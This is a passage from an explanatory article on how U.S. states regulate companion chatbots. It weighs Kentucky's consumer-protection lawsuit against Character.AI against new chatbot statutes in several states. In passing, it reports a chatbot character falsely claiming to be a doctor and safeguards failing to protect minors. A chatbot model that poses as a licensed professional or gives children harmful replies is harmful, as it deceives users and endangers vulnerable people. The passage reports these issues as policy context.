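General laws also tend to keep applying as products change. Detailed rules for companion chatbots written in 2023 might have missed voice calls or image generation, but a ban on deception covers a false safety claim about any feature. A lawsuit also lets the state demand internal records, which a new statute may not do.

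The objection is that a company can't tell from words like "deceptive" and "unconscionable" what it has to build. Coleman says Character.AI's safeguards fell short of industry standards but doesn't say which standards. A company would learn from his complaint that asking for a birth date is not enough, but it wouldn't learn whether a selfie check is enough or how many harmful replies a filter may miss. It might find out only after a judge had ruled on years of past conduct.

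States can also treat the same conduct differently. A chatbot character's claim to be a doctor may violate licensing law in Pennsylvania and be evidence of deception in Kentucky. Even within Kentucky, Coleman's suits against TikTok, Roblox and Character.AI are before judges in three counties, none of whom has to follow the others. A settlement applies only to the company that signs it. Meta's new safety measures did not bind its competitors, and Meta soon urged them to adopt similar ones. OpenAI also says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Both companies have an interest in rivals bearing the same costs, but a rule for one platform does little to protect a child who can switch to another.

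State legislatures have begun writing more specific rules. By February 2026, California and New York required companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to have safety protocols, and Nevada and Utah had laws on chatbots and mental health. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, was tracking about 70 more chatbot bills. Consumer groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, had drafted a model law that would treat chatbots as products, define when their makers are liable and let an attorney general write safety rules.

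These laws address the complaint about vagueness better than the one about inconsistency. Laura VanDruff, a lawyer at Kelley Drye & Warren, told Bloomberg Government that legislatures agreed on the need for more protection but not on how to provide it. Fifty detailed statutes could differ from one another more than fifty broadly similar consumer protection acts do. Companies would have a single standard only if there were a national law or if states agreed to copy one another.

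A state can use both approaches. Nebraska is suing OpenAI under both its general consumer laws and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which covers how online services treat children. Kentucky's House Bill 869, by contrast, raised the possible penalties for every kind of business but does not specify how a chatbot company should check a user's age.

Kentucky's experience also weakens the argument that suing is faster than waiting for a chatbot law. Coleman could sue without one, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a ruling. Character.AI had announced its biggest change, ending open-ended chat for under-18s, before he filed. The families' lawsuits and the states' investigations probably contributed to that decision, so legal pressure may have brought about the change sooner than a court order would have.
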